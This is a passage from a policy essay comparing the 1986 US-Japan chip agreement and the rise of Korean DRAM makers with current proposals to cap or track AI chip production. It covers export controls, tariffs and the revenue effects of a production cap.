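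Irwin's judgment that higher DRAM prices "accelerated the entry" of the Korean firms is more careful than Kim's. Kim argues that the trade dispute, not free market forces, created the opportunity, but relies on American accounts of the dispute and does not estimate how much the computer boom would have raised prices anyway. Samsung had already kept investing through two years of very low prices, so it would probably have survived until the boom without the agreement. It would have had less money for the 4M chip, the generation in which it nearly caught up.

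### When the lead changed

Korean firms replaced little of the output Japan cut when MITI's restraint was tightest. Samsung had 5.6 percent of the world memory market in 1988 and accounted for over 70 percent of Korea's chip exports, so Korean firms together had perhaps 8 percent of the market.

Their larger gains came later. In the table below, the earlier figures come from Irwin and Kim, and those for 1997 and 1998 are estimates by the research firm IDC, reported by SK hynix, the successor to Hyundai's chip business. Shares are of DRAMs unless marked otherwise.

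| Year | Korean share | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1.4 percent (Samsung only, all memory chips) | About 75 percent |
| 1988 | 5.6 percent (Samsung only, all memory chips) | – |
| 1993 | 10.2 percent (Samsung only, all memory chips) | – |
| About 1994 | Between 20 and 30 percent | About 48 percent |
| 1997 | 34 percent | – |
| 1998 | 41 percent | 37 percent (a forecast made in 1995) |

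By 1993 Samsung was the largest DRAM producer, although Japan still had a larger total share than Korea, split among half a dozen companies. Korea passed Japan several years later. *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, a history in the Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily, credits Samsung with the world's first 64M DRAM in 1992. By 1998 Samsung had more than 20 percent of DRAM revenue and Hyundai had 12.5 percent, according to HPCwire's *Commercial News* (2000).

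Korean firms' gains in the American market were already obvious in 1992. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1993) measures sales in bits, so a 4M chip counts four times as much as a 1M chip. By that measure, Korean imports rose from 14.2 percent of American DRAM consumption in 1989 to 30.0 percent in the first nine months of 1992. By then the price floors and MITI's production cuts were doing little to restrain Japanese firms, so the restraint cannot directly explain these gains. The restraint could still have helped indirectly, through the factories and research that the profits of 1988 had paid for.

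### Other causes of the Korean rise

Japanese costs rose in dollars after 1985. Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989) gives an average exchange rate of 238 yen to the dollar in 1985 and 130 in 1988. A chip that cost ¥476 to make would have cost $2.00 at the first rate and $3.66 at the second. The strong yen hurt Japanese exporters in the same years as the agreement, so the two effects cannot be separated by timing alone. The strong yen also raised costs in Korea, where chipmakers imported most of their production equipment, much of it from Japan.

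The government support that mattered most to Korean chipmakers came before 1983. In the 1970s the state lent heavily to companies entering industries such as steel and shipbuilding, at interest rates below inflation, on condition that they exported. These loans helped the chaebol grow large enough to absorb huge losses on chips. According to Kim, however, the chipmakers got no significant direct help during their worst years, from 1983 to 1986. The government was trying to withdraw from industrial policy and feared American complaints. Officials even persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing its 256K chip.

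Direct government support began in August 1986 with a joint project to develop the 4M DRAM. The government side paid about $50 million, and Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar together paid about $47 million. The firms refused to share a laboratory, but employees of each sat on the committees that reviewed the others' progress, so Hyundai and Goldstar still learned from Samsung. Samsung could have developed the chip without the project, though perhaps more slowly. Public money therefore did more to help Hyundai and Goldstar become strong DRAM makers than to help Samsung become one.

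Demand also shifted toward low-priced producers. Micron told the U.S. International Trade Commission that personal computers used 70 to 80 percent of DRAMs, and falling computer prices pushed their makers to look for cheaper memory. Buyers still most often ranked quality first, but the vast majority rated Korean chips as good as American ones, so makers of cheap computers presumably had little reason to pay extra for a more established supplier.

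The Korean firms had also become very good manufacturers. Kim cites a finding by Japan's Nomura Research Institute that from 1990 they got better results from their investment than Japanese producers did. One possible reason is that they could choose the best equipment from Japan and the United States, whereas Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual suppliers. This explanation comes from Hyundai's own research institute, but Nomura's finding gives it some support.

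Investment best explains how Japanese firms lost their lead in DRAMs to Korean firms. The Japanese firms had gained it by investing when American firms held back, but they cut investment sharply after 1984 while Samsung kept building. Hitachi cut again in the early 1990s, as Korea's share of the American market was doubling. It is unclear how far MITI encouraged the cuts after 1984.

Because Korean firms were willing to invest during the slump, they were ready to benefit when most American firms were not. The agreement and the computer boom explain why the rewards came as early as 1987 and 1988. The agreement explains much less about the 1990s, when the Korean firms were competing on cost and on newer chips.

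### Did the agreement ruin Japan's chip industry?

A broader popular claim is that the agreement caused the decline of Japan's whole chip industry. The best argument for it is that Samsung was losing heavily in 1986 and the Japanese firms had far more experience in making DRAMs. Without the agreement, they could have kept prices low until Samsung gave up, as most American DRAM makers already had. Instead, the price floors and MITI's production cuts kept them from responding freely to the Korean firms, which faced no such limits and later overtook them.

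That argument assumes the Japanese firms could have won. They were losing money as well, and Samsung and Hyundai were willing to keep covering their chip losses with money from their other businesses. A longer price war might only have weakened both sides. Robert Noyce of Intel thought in 1986 that the Korean advance had already made the Japanese low-price strategy unworkable.

The high profits of 1988 are the main evidence against the claim. Irwin notes that Japanese firms could put the $1.2 billion they reportedly made on the 1M DRAM into research and better products. The cost of developing a new generation was rising fast, according to figures in van de Gevel (1996), in *From Strategic Trade Policy to Strategic Alliances in the Global Semiconductor Industry*:

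| DRAM generation | Development cost |
|---|---|
| 256K | $110 million |
| 1M | $250 million |
| 4M | $400 million |
| 16M | $850 million |

Split equally among six companies, one year's profit of $1.2 billion on one product would have given each $200 million, half the cost of developing a 4M chip. The agreement therefore did not deprive its targets of the means to compete.

The dates also fit poorly with the claim that the agreement ruined Japan's chip industry. In 1991, five years into the agreement, Japanese companies had 46 percent of the world chip market to American companies' 39 percent, and were still outspending their foreign rivals on research and equipment. By 1995 their share had fallen to 39.5 percent, but the market had grown so much that their sales had more than doubled. The two industries were almost equal in size when van de Gevel wrote about them in 1996.

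Damage in chipmaking takes years to appear, because today's market share depends on factories and designs that firms paid for several years ago. The profits Japanese firms made in 1988 therefore don't rule out the agreement as a cause of the industry's later decline. But the longer the delay, the more other decisions could have contributed, including the investment cuts of the early 1990s. The agreement probably helped to create Japan's strongest competitor in DRAMs. Blaming it for the decline of the whole industry also requires explaining why Japanese firms did not use their profits and their lead to prevent that decline.

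### The dumping case against Korea, 1992–93

American DRAM makers also benefited from the high prices only briefly. The American industry, which includes the US plants of Japanese companies, made an operating profit of $515 million on DRAMs and memory modules in 1989, then lost $164 million in 1990 and $253 million in 1991. The price floors on Japanese chips stayed in force until mid-1991, but they did not limit Korean competition.

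On 22 April 1992 Micron filed a dumping petition against Korean DRAMs of 1 megabit and above, made by companies including its former licensee. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* reported that August that Korea's small home market left its chipmakers even more dependent on exports than Japanese chipmakers, and more vulnerable to trade retaliation.

Korea offered an agreement modeled on Japan's, which would have let Korean firms keep the extra money buyers paid. Micron opposed the offer, and the United States did not accept it.

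The case therefore went to a final ruling, and the dumping margins were small. In April 1993 the Commerce Department set them at 11.45 percent for Hyundai, 4.97 percent for Goldstar and 0.82 percent for Samsung. It lowered Samsung's to 0.74 percent in the duty order the next month. At that rate, the duty on a $10 chip would be about 7 cents. Margins as low as Samsung's would have given the United States far less to bargain with than it had against Japan in 1986.

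The U.S. International Trade Commission split 3 to 3 on whether the imports had injured the American industry, and under American law a tie counts as a finding of injury. The three commissioners who found injury pointed to Korea's rapidly growing market share and to Korean prices that were often below American ones. Anne Brunsdale, who had dissented in the Japanese 64K case seven years earlier, was among the three who disagreed. These three argued that memory prices normally fall as firms learn, that the average dumping margin was only 3.89 percent, and that many buyers would have bought Korean chips at fair prices anyway or switched to other imports. The last point is another example of the problem of outsiders, since a restraint on Korea would have sent some business to producers in third countries.

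In March 1993 the European Community set a duty of 24.7 percent on Korean DRAMs but accepted promises from Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar to respect minimum prices for five years. Each company's minimum price was its lowest production cost for a given chip size plus at least 9.5 percent. The minimum prices did not directly limit how many chips the firms could sell, and Korea's share of the world market kept growing while they were in force.

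Micron and the Korean firms challenged the American rulings in court. After the court sent the case back, the Commerce Department found in August 1995 that Samsung's dumping margin was too small to count, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission.

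## Proposals to cap AI chips and recent American pressure on chip-producing allies

Samsung and SK Hynix (formerly Hyundai's chip business) grew without being bound by the 1986 agreement. They now make most of the high-speed memory in AI chips, so any cap on those chips would have to include them. Two groups of researchers have proposed such a cap. Since 2022 the United States has pressed its chip-producing allies hard, but its aims have been to keep chips away from China and to move production to America.

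### The MIRI draft agreement

Advocates of a worldwide cap on AI chip production fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could escape human control. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can police software.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), about a quarter of what the Chinese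 model DeepSeek-R1 used. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft lets chip production continue. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 of Article VI makes a production cap optional. The treaty's Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips." These limits should leave room for replacing aging chips and for modest growth in approved uses.

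This cap is meant to prevent "breakout," in which a country leaves the treaty and races to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. A country with a large surplus of chips could do this faster. While the treaty holds, it is meant to rely mainly on the limits on training and research. Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips, but only as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible, because the chips are useful for running existing AI systems. The same position appears in the notes to an earlier draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It.

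Some arithmetic shows what a replacement-only cap might mean. If chips last L years and factories make P of them a year, the stock settles at

stock = P × L

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each lasts five years, producing about 4 million a year would keep the stock steady. But if each new chip did twice the work of the one it replaced, the world's AI computing power would still double in five years. A cap would therefore have to limit computing power as well as the number of chips. Paragraph 7 of the draft gives no unit, though the draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents and restricts research into faster chips.

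Better software would also weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same chips could train nine times as many models of that level. The draft restricts research on training methods for this reason, and a production cap without such a restriction would delay AI progress much less.

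### National production quotas

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give the cap a larger role. They want to slow the growth of computing power directly, so that regulators have time to develop safety tests and other controls. Chip-producing governments, such as those of the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers.

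A company would need a license to produce more than a set number of high-performance chips. It would record every batch of wafers, and inspectors would compare the records with factory output and shipments. A company that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its license, or lose access to the machines and design software it needs. Governments could adjust the quotas as demand, stockpiles or the assessed danger changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments are willing to do any of this yet.

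### Proposals that track chips without capping them

Production caps are unusual even among proposals to restrain AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found caps in only these two, while six would track chip production. (Koopmanschap helped write the quota proposal.) They think tracking is enough as long as so few factories can make the chips, and they treat a halt to production as the last resort. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so they do not consider whether Taiwan or South Korea would agree to a halt.

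Newer plans also favor tracking. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the MIRI draft and proposes sending new chips only to monitored data centers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with governments and accept inspections. Plan A includes tradable production limits as a possible measure only for consumer hardware, and only if output were on course to roughly double. Smaller powers that join would also be offered a share of computing capacity.

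| Proposal | Production | Sales | Existing chips | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Tracked, with an optional annual cap | Every sale tracked; sales outside the treaty normally refused | Large clusters moved to monitored sites | Large training runs banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | National quotas | Export licenses and limits for each buyer | Registry of owners and transfers | Limits built into hardware |
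| *The Closing Window* | Tracked | New chips only to monitored data centers | Large clusters moved to monitored sites | Large training runs banned |
| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | Factories inspected | Buyers registered; resale needs permission | Data centers registered and inspected | Shared ceiling on computing power |

Neither proposal for a cap cites the 1986 agreement as a precedent for limiting production. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to OPEC's oil quotas, American limits on the manufacture of controlled drugs, and a 1933 law that paid American farmers to grow less. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on arms control, including the inspection of missile factories under a 1987 treaty. They do cite COCOM, the Cold War export-control committee whose licenses MITI used to check chip prices. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names precedents from the naval treaty of 1922 to nuclear arms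 reductions but also omits the chip agreement. The omission is surprising because MITI's production cuts are a well-documented case of a government restraining chip output under foreign pressure.

### Where AI chips come from

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese companies supply about half of the world's silicon wafers, most of the light-sensitive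 chemicals for advanced chips, and much of the other factory equipment.

An AI chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one sets the limit:

finished chips = the smaller of (processors) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per processor)

Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a million stacks are enough for 125,000 chips, however many processors TSMC makes. In principle, a limit on one component could cap the finished product, although China is developing its own supply chain outside these companies.

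### Equipment controls in Japan and the Netherlands

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. American equipment makers lost orders that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have filled. The US government asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls.

The United States did not publicly threaten duties or sanctions, as it had in 1986, but it could act alone because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gave it a basis for applying its own export law to them. American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in late January 2023, less than four months after the American rules, and published no text. In March, Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, which took effect on 23 July. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months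 after Washington's.

Both governments used their own laws and licensing systems and avoided naming China as the target, so they could present the controls as national decisions and still approve individual sales. The immediate cost was also small. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, as Chinese customers bought machines that were still available.

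In October 2023 the United States extended its own export rules to some older ASML machines without waiting for a Dutch decision. The Dutch government introduced a matching license requirement in September 2024, agreeing to a restriction that was already in force in exchange for regaining control over how to apply it to those machines.

### Controls that need no allied consent

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC, for example, cannot legally ship a covered AI chip to China without an American license, even if no party to the sale is American. The Commerce Department extended the rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and to more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The 2024 equipment rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had adopted their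 own controls, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

Washington has also used exemptions to keep leverage over Korean companies. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that depend on American equipment. The Commerce Department gave them a one-year exemption in October 2022 and an open-ended one in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the exemption, and at the end of the year it substituted approval for 2026 only, so the companies have to ask again each year.

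The rule works less well against smugglers, because American officials cannot arrest people in Taiwan, so the United States used trade negotiations to get Taiwan to strengthen its own enforcement. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported in June that Taiwan did not treat unauthorized AI chip exports to China as a crime, though its government was considering stricter controls. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* links the planned penalties to Taiwan's tariff deal with the United States. Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) reports that by November the economy ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the American rule under that deal.

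### Tariffs and investment deals

In April 2025 President Trump announced high tariffs on most trading partners and opened a separate investigation that could lead to tariffs on chips. In August he threatened a 100 percent chip tariff, with an exemption for companies building factories in the United States. The deals that followed covered both the general tariffs and the chip tariffs.

| Economy | General tariff announced, April 2025 | Deal | Main promise to the United States | Terms for chips |
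|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 24 percent | 15 percent, July 2025 | $550 billion of investment | No worse than any other partner's |
| European Union, including the Netherlands | 20 percent | 15 percent, July 2025 | Purchases including $40 billion of American AI chips | No more than 15 percent |
| South Korea | 25 percent | 15 percent, July 2025, with details in November | $350 billion of investment | No worse than those of a comparable competitor |
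| Taiwan | 32 percent | 15 percent, January 2026 | $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees | Duty-free allowance for companies building American factories |

Japan and the European Union took less than four months to agree, while Taiwan took more than nine. Taiwan's tariff-free import allowance rewards companies for adding capacity in the United States. A company building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned output under the allowance, falling to 1.5 times once the factory is finished.

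Taiwan also refused a major demand. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted half of America's chip supply to be made in the United States and the other half in Taiwan. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her team had never agreed to such a split and would not, but Taiwan still got a deal four months later.

The chip tariff has so far been narrow. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, describes a 25 percent duty that exempts chips for American data centers. A review that could end this exemption was due on 1 July 2026, but the government had not published it by late August. In September, Lutnick repeated the larger threat, saying that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

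South Korea had reason to worry about that threat despite its deal. Its government had obtained equal treatment with competitors but no exemption (Stan, *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, 2026). The government confirmed that chip investment was part of the continuing talks, and its industry minister said Washington had given no date for new tariffs (The Korea Times, *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged*, 2026). SK Hynix was considering a $45 billion investment in New York, but by early November the plan was meeting resistance (Lee, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, 2026).

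In February 2026, after the deals, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the general tariffs did not authorize them. In July the administration turned to Section 301, the law the chipmakers had used in 1985. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, reports duties on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labor. South Korea did not abandon its investment promise after the ruling, and in September it was still working on its first project. The ruling did not affect the possible chip tariff, which rests on a different law.

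### Denying chips to one buyer

US export controls since 2022 restrict who may buy advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, but they do not limit how many AI chips TSMC may make. Suppose factories make 100 chips and China would have bought 15. If the United States blocks those sales while other customers are waiting, those customers buy the 15 chips and output stays at 100. A cap of 80 would reduce the total supply by 20. Controls on equipment can limit China's future production, but factories elsewhere can still expand.

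*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington policy institute CNAS, reported that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. When chips are this scarce, an allied chipmaker can lose a Chinese order at little cost because it can sell the same capacity to someone else. It could not replace sales lost to a worldwide cap this way, though higher prices might compensate it.

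Two American rules on sales to particular countries have come closer to limiting quantities. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, but it exempted Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. The administration formally withdrew the rule on 16 November 2026 and required export licenses the same day for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop China from using chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

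The other limit dates from January 2026, when the Commerce Department allowed sales of some AI chips to China up to half the volume sold to American customers. That ceiling rises as American sales grow, so it gives a chipmaker no reason to produce less.

As of early December 2026, the United States is not publicly known to have asked any ally to cap its total output of AI chips. In the tariff talks, Washington has asked Taiwanese and Korean companies to build more factories in the United States.

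## What carries over from 1986 to an AI chip cap

Someone who wants a limit on AI chips could point to 1986 and argue that Washington should press Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to cut output. The argument needs five premises:

1. The United States can threaten its allies with losses larger than the cost of a cap.
2. So few firms make AI chips that governments can check their output.
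3. Higher prices can make up for the sales that the restrained firms lose.
4. Producers outside the cap cannot fill the gap.
5. Buyers in the United States will put up with scarce and expensive chips.

Each of these was at least partly true of memory chips in 1987. The first and third are linked, because Washington needs a smaller threat if the ally's firms profit from the cap.

### Threatening an ally during a boom

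Japanese memory makers were losing money in 1986, so a deal that raised prices cost them little. TSMC, by contrast, has just had its most profitable quarter ever. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports revenue of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion this year and is working on about 25 construction projects. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that it did not intend to leave business to others, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

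High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brings in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue (Zheng 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*). If a cap cut that business by a fifth and prices stayed the same, TSMC would lose about $6.4 billion in revenue a quarter. The American tariffs of 1987 covered $300 million of Japanese goods, and a threat on that scale, even adjusted for inflation, would be far too small to outweigh that loss.

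The boom raises the cost of accepting a cap, so the threatened penalty has to be more likely to meet the earlier condition for giving in, p > (S − A) / (S − D). The invented values are still 100 for carrying on as before and 50 for refusing and suffering the penalty. When signing cost Japan 20 points, the chance of the penalty had to exceed 40 percent. If a cap costs Taiwan 40 points, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. If it costs 60, a threat of that size won't work even if the penalty is certain.

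Washington would also struggle to find a suitable target for tariffs. TSMC makes so many of the most advanced processors that a tariff on them would fall mainly on American companies with nowhere else to buy. In 1987 officials avoided this problem by choosing Japanese goods that Americans could mostly get from other producers. They could try that again, since Taiwan and South Korea export plenty of goods besides chips. Chips made up nearly a third of Taiwan's goods exports in 2019 and almost a fifth of South Korea's (Bown 2020, *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*).

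Bown also describes a much stronger threat. In 2019 the United States restricted American chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, which then bought from chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington responded by threatening to cut those chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they kept supplying Huawei. A leading factory cannot run for long without these, so a chipmaker would lose much more by being cut off than by accepting almost any cap. The United States still has the legal basis for this threat. The Commerce Department revised its chip rules in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide.

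An ally might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would shut down TSMC and stop the supply of chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as AI. But a government that wanted fewer AI chips would lose less by doing this than one that wanted a cheap supply of them, so Taiwan would find the threat more believable if it thought Washington sincerely wanted fewer. Each use would also weaken the threat by giving every ally a new reason to replace American tools.

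### Counting wafers, packages and memory stacks

The second premise looks better now than it did in 1986. MITI and the Commerce Department had to judge whether a price was below cost, which depended on old data and on accounting rules that the firms could dispute, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap would count chips.

They could also check one count against another. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an AI chip may contain more than one:

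AI chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per chip

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, 70 percent of the dies work, and each chip uses two. That makes 210,000 chips. At eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory per chip, they need 1.68 million stacks. If the memory makers report shipping 2 million, inspectors have to find out what happened to 320,000 stacks, enough for another 40,000 chips. To hide those chips, the processor factory, the packaging plant and the memory maker would all have to give false figures, and they may be in different countries. (Stocks and breakage would explain some gaps.)

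American rules already address the possible objection that a factory knows what it is making but not what the customer will use it for. They presume that certain advanced logic chips are for data centers unless the supplier can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, as Morrison Foerster explains. Chip factories and packaging companies must therefore already examine their customers' designs, though they do so to find out who is buying, not how many chips they buy.

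A cap could be measured in "total processing performance," the unit used in the same rule. That rule requires a license when exporters know their chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing. Unlike a cap on the number of chips, a cap in this unit would not loosen each time a new chip did the work of two old ones.

Tracking chips after the sale is much harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China, but in December 2026 he acknowledged that it had happened (Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026)). PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that the scandal has set off a debate over whether the United States is doing enough to stop such sales.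 An output cap is less exposed to this problem because smuggled chips still count toward the limit.

Inspectors' access to factories is the weak point of an AI chip cap. Japan told Washington and GATT different things about its production cuts, so a cap would work better if foreign inspectors could see the production counts for themselves. TSMC would have to let them into its factories, and its manufacturing methods are among its most valuable secrets.

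### What a cap would do to revenue

Japanese chipmakers sold fewer memory chips in 1987 but got more for each one. Whether that would happen with AI chips depends mostly on how buyers react to the price. This example uses invented figures, though the price is close to what an H100 cost in 2025:

- Without a cap, producers would sell 1 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, for $30 billion.
- The cap allows 800,000 chips, a cut of 20 percent.
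- Every producer is under the cap, and buyers' demand does not otherwise change.
- The elasticity e is the same at every price, so the new price is $30,000 × 0.8^(−1/e).

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Price per chip | Total sales | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $91,600 | $73.2 billion | +144 percent |
| 0.5 | $46,900 | $37.5 billion | +25 percent |
| 0.7 | $41,300 | $33.0 billion | +10 percent |
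| 1.0 | $37,500 | $30.0 billion | None |
| 1.5 | $34,800 | $27.8 billion | −7 percent |
| 2.0 | $33,500 | $26.8 billion | −11 percent |

A cap raises producers' revenue if the price elasticity of demand for chips, e, is below 1 and lowers it if e is above 1. Producers also save the cost of the chips they do not make. If that saving is a fifth of the old price per chip, their profits rise as long as e is below about 1.2.

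There is no good estimate of e for AI chips. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), reports short-run elasticities just above 1 in a related market, the one for tokens, the units of text by which companies pay to use AI models. But it compares providers of the same model, and a customer can switch providers more easily than give up AI, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Chips are also only part of the cost of a token. If they are half of it, a 10 percent rise in chip prices raises the cost of tokens by about 5 percent, and chip purchases should respond about half as strongly as they would if chips were the whole cost.

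*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models electricity use, assumes elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, based on studies of internet services. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that the elasticity is above 1, because developers respond to cheaper computing by building more complex agents that use more of it. That result is theoretical and concerns prices falling over time. In the first year or two of a cap, the elasticity seems more likely to be in the lower half of the range, in which case producers' revenue would rise.

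The table is unreliable for a tight cap when e is low. It assumes that buyers respond equally strongly at every price, which cannot hold as prices keep rising, because no one has unlimited money for chips. If demand instead follows a straight line and e is 0.7 at the starting point, producers' revenue peaks when output is cut by 15 percent, returns to its starting level at a 30 percent cut, and is 14 percent below that level at a 50 percent cut.

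In a growing market, a cap can become tighter without anyone changing it. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44 percent in 2026. If AI chip output would otherwise grow that fast, a freeze would leave it 31 percent lower than it would have been after one year and 52 percent lower after two. Demand would also grow, so the firms might still earn more than they do today, but they would compare the cap with the growth they had given up.

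#### Who would receive the money

Japanese firms in 1987 designed, made and sold their own memory chips, so they received the higher price. With AI chips, TSMC would have to share the increase with designers such as Nvidia. Suppose TSMC gets $5,000 of the $30,000 price. In the table row where e is 1.5 and the price rises by $4,800, TSMC loses a fifth of its revenue from these chips if Nvidia keeps the whole increase. If TSMC gets the whole increase, its revenue from them rises by 57 percent, even though total sales fall. TSMC needs about a quarter of the increase to break even.

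TSMC could probably get that much if Taiwan gave it the production permits, because chip designers would be competing for a fixed number of wafers. But if Taiwan cut processor output by 20 percent, the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix would sell fewer stacks of high-bandwidth memory and have no reason to expect a better price. South Korea could therefore lose from a cap that made Taiwan richer. The 1986 agreement did not have this problem, because it restrained finished chips from one country.

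#### Firms that already profit from scarcity

Recent memory sales show how much producers can earn when supply is short. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that global DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent from a year earlier. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue from flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, rose about 400 percent in a year, while shipments, measured in bits, grew 14 percent. The average price per bit must therefore have more than quadrupled. These figures do not give an elasticity, because demand also rose sharply.

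Today's high memory prices weaken the offer Washington could make. In 1986 the Japanese firms needed help to raise prices, but memory makers now have high prices already and are free to expand. They might become more interested later, since most major new factories will not start production until 2028, according to iFeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Memory makers have been through many gluts, and a limit that stopped all of them from overbuilding could be attractive just before the next one. TSMC has less to fear from a glut, since Wei says the gap between supply and demand is still large.

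### Producers outside a cap

Samsung could license its first memory designs and buy equipment freely. A newcomer to leading-edge processors today would need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands does not allow to be exported to China. If the countries that make the equipment support a cap, they can keep most newcomers out.

The outsiders that matter are Chinese companies already in business. The largest Chinese DRAM maker, CXMT, was founded in 2016, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It had 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier (Park (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%*). The shortage has helped CXMT as the shortage of 1987–88 helped Samsung. CXMT expected to earn about $19.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same months of 2025 (Li (2026), *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*).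 China's 12 listed memory makers together went from a small loss to a profit of 117.2 billion yuan in the first half (Yicai (2026), *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit*).

CXMT is spending on capacity. According to Notebookcheck, it builds its factory cleanrooms in 12 months, about half the usual time. It was processing roughly 200,000 wafers a month, was expected to reach 350,000 by the end of 2026, and planned to reach 600,000 eventually.

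| | Samsung in the 1980s | CXMT now |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Decision to enter in 1983 | Founded in 2016 |
| Equipment | Free to buy from Japan and the United States | Subject to American, Japanese and Dutch controls |
| Market share | 5.6 percent of memory chips in 1988 | 9 percent of DRAM revenue in late 2026 |
| Effect of the shortage | Recovered five years of investment in about a year | About $19.7 billion of profit in nine months |
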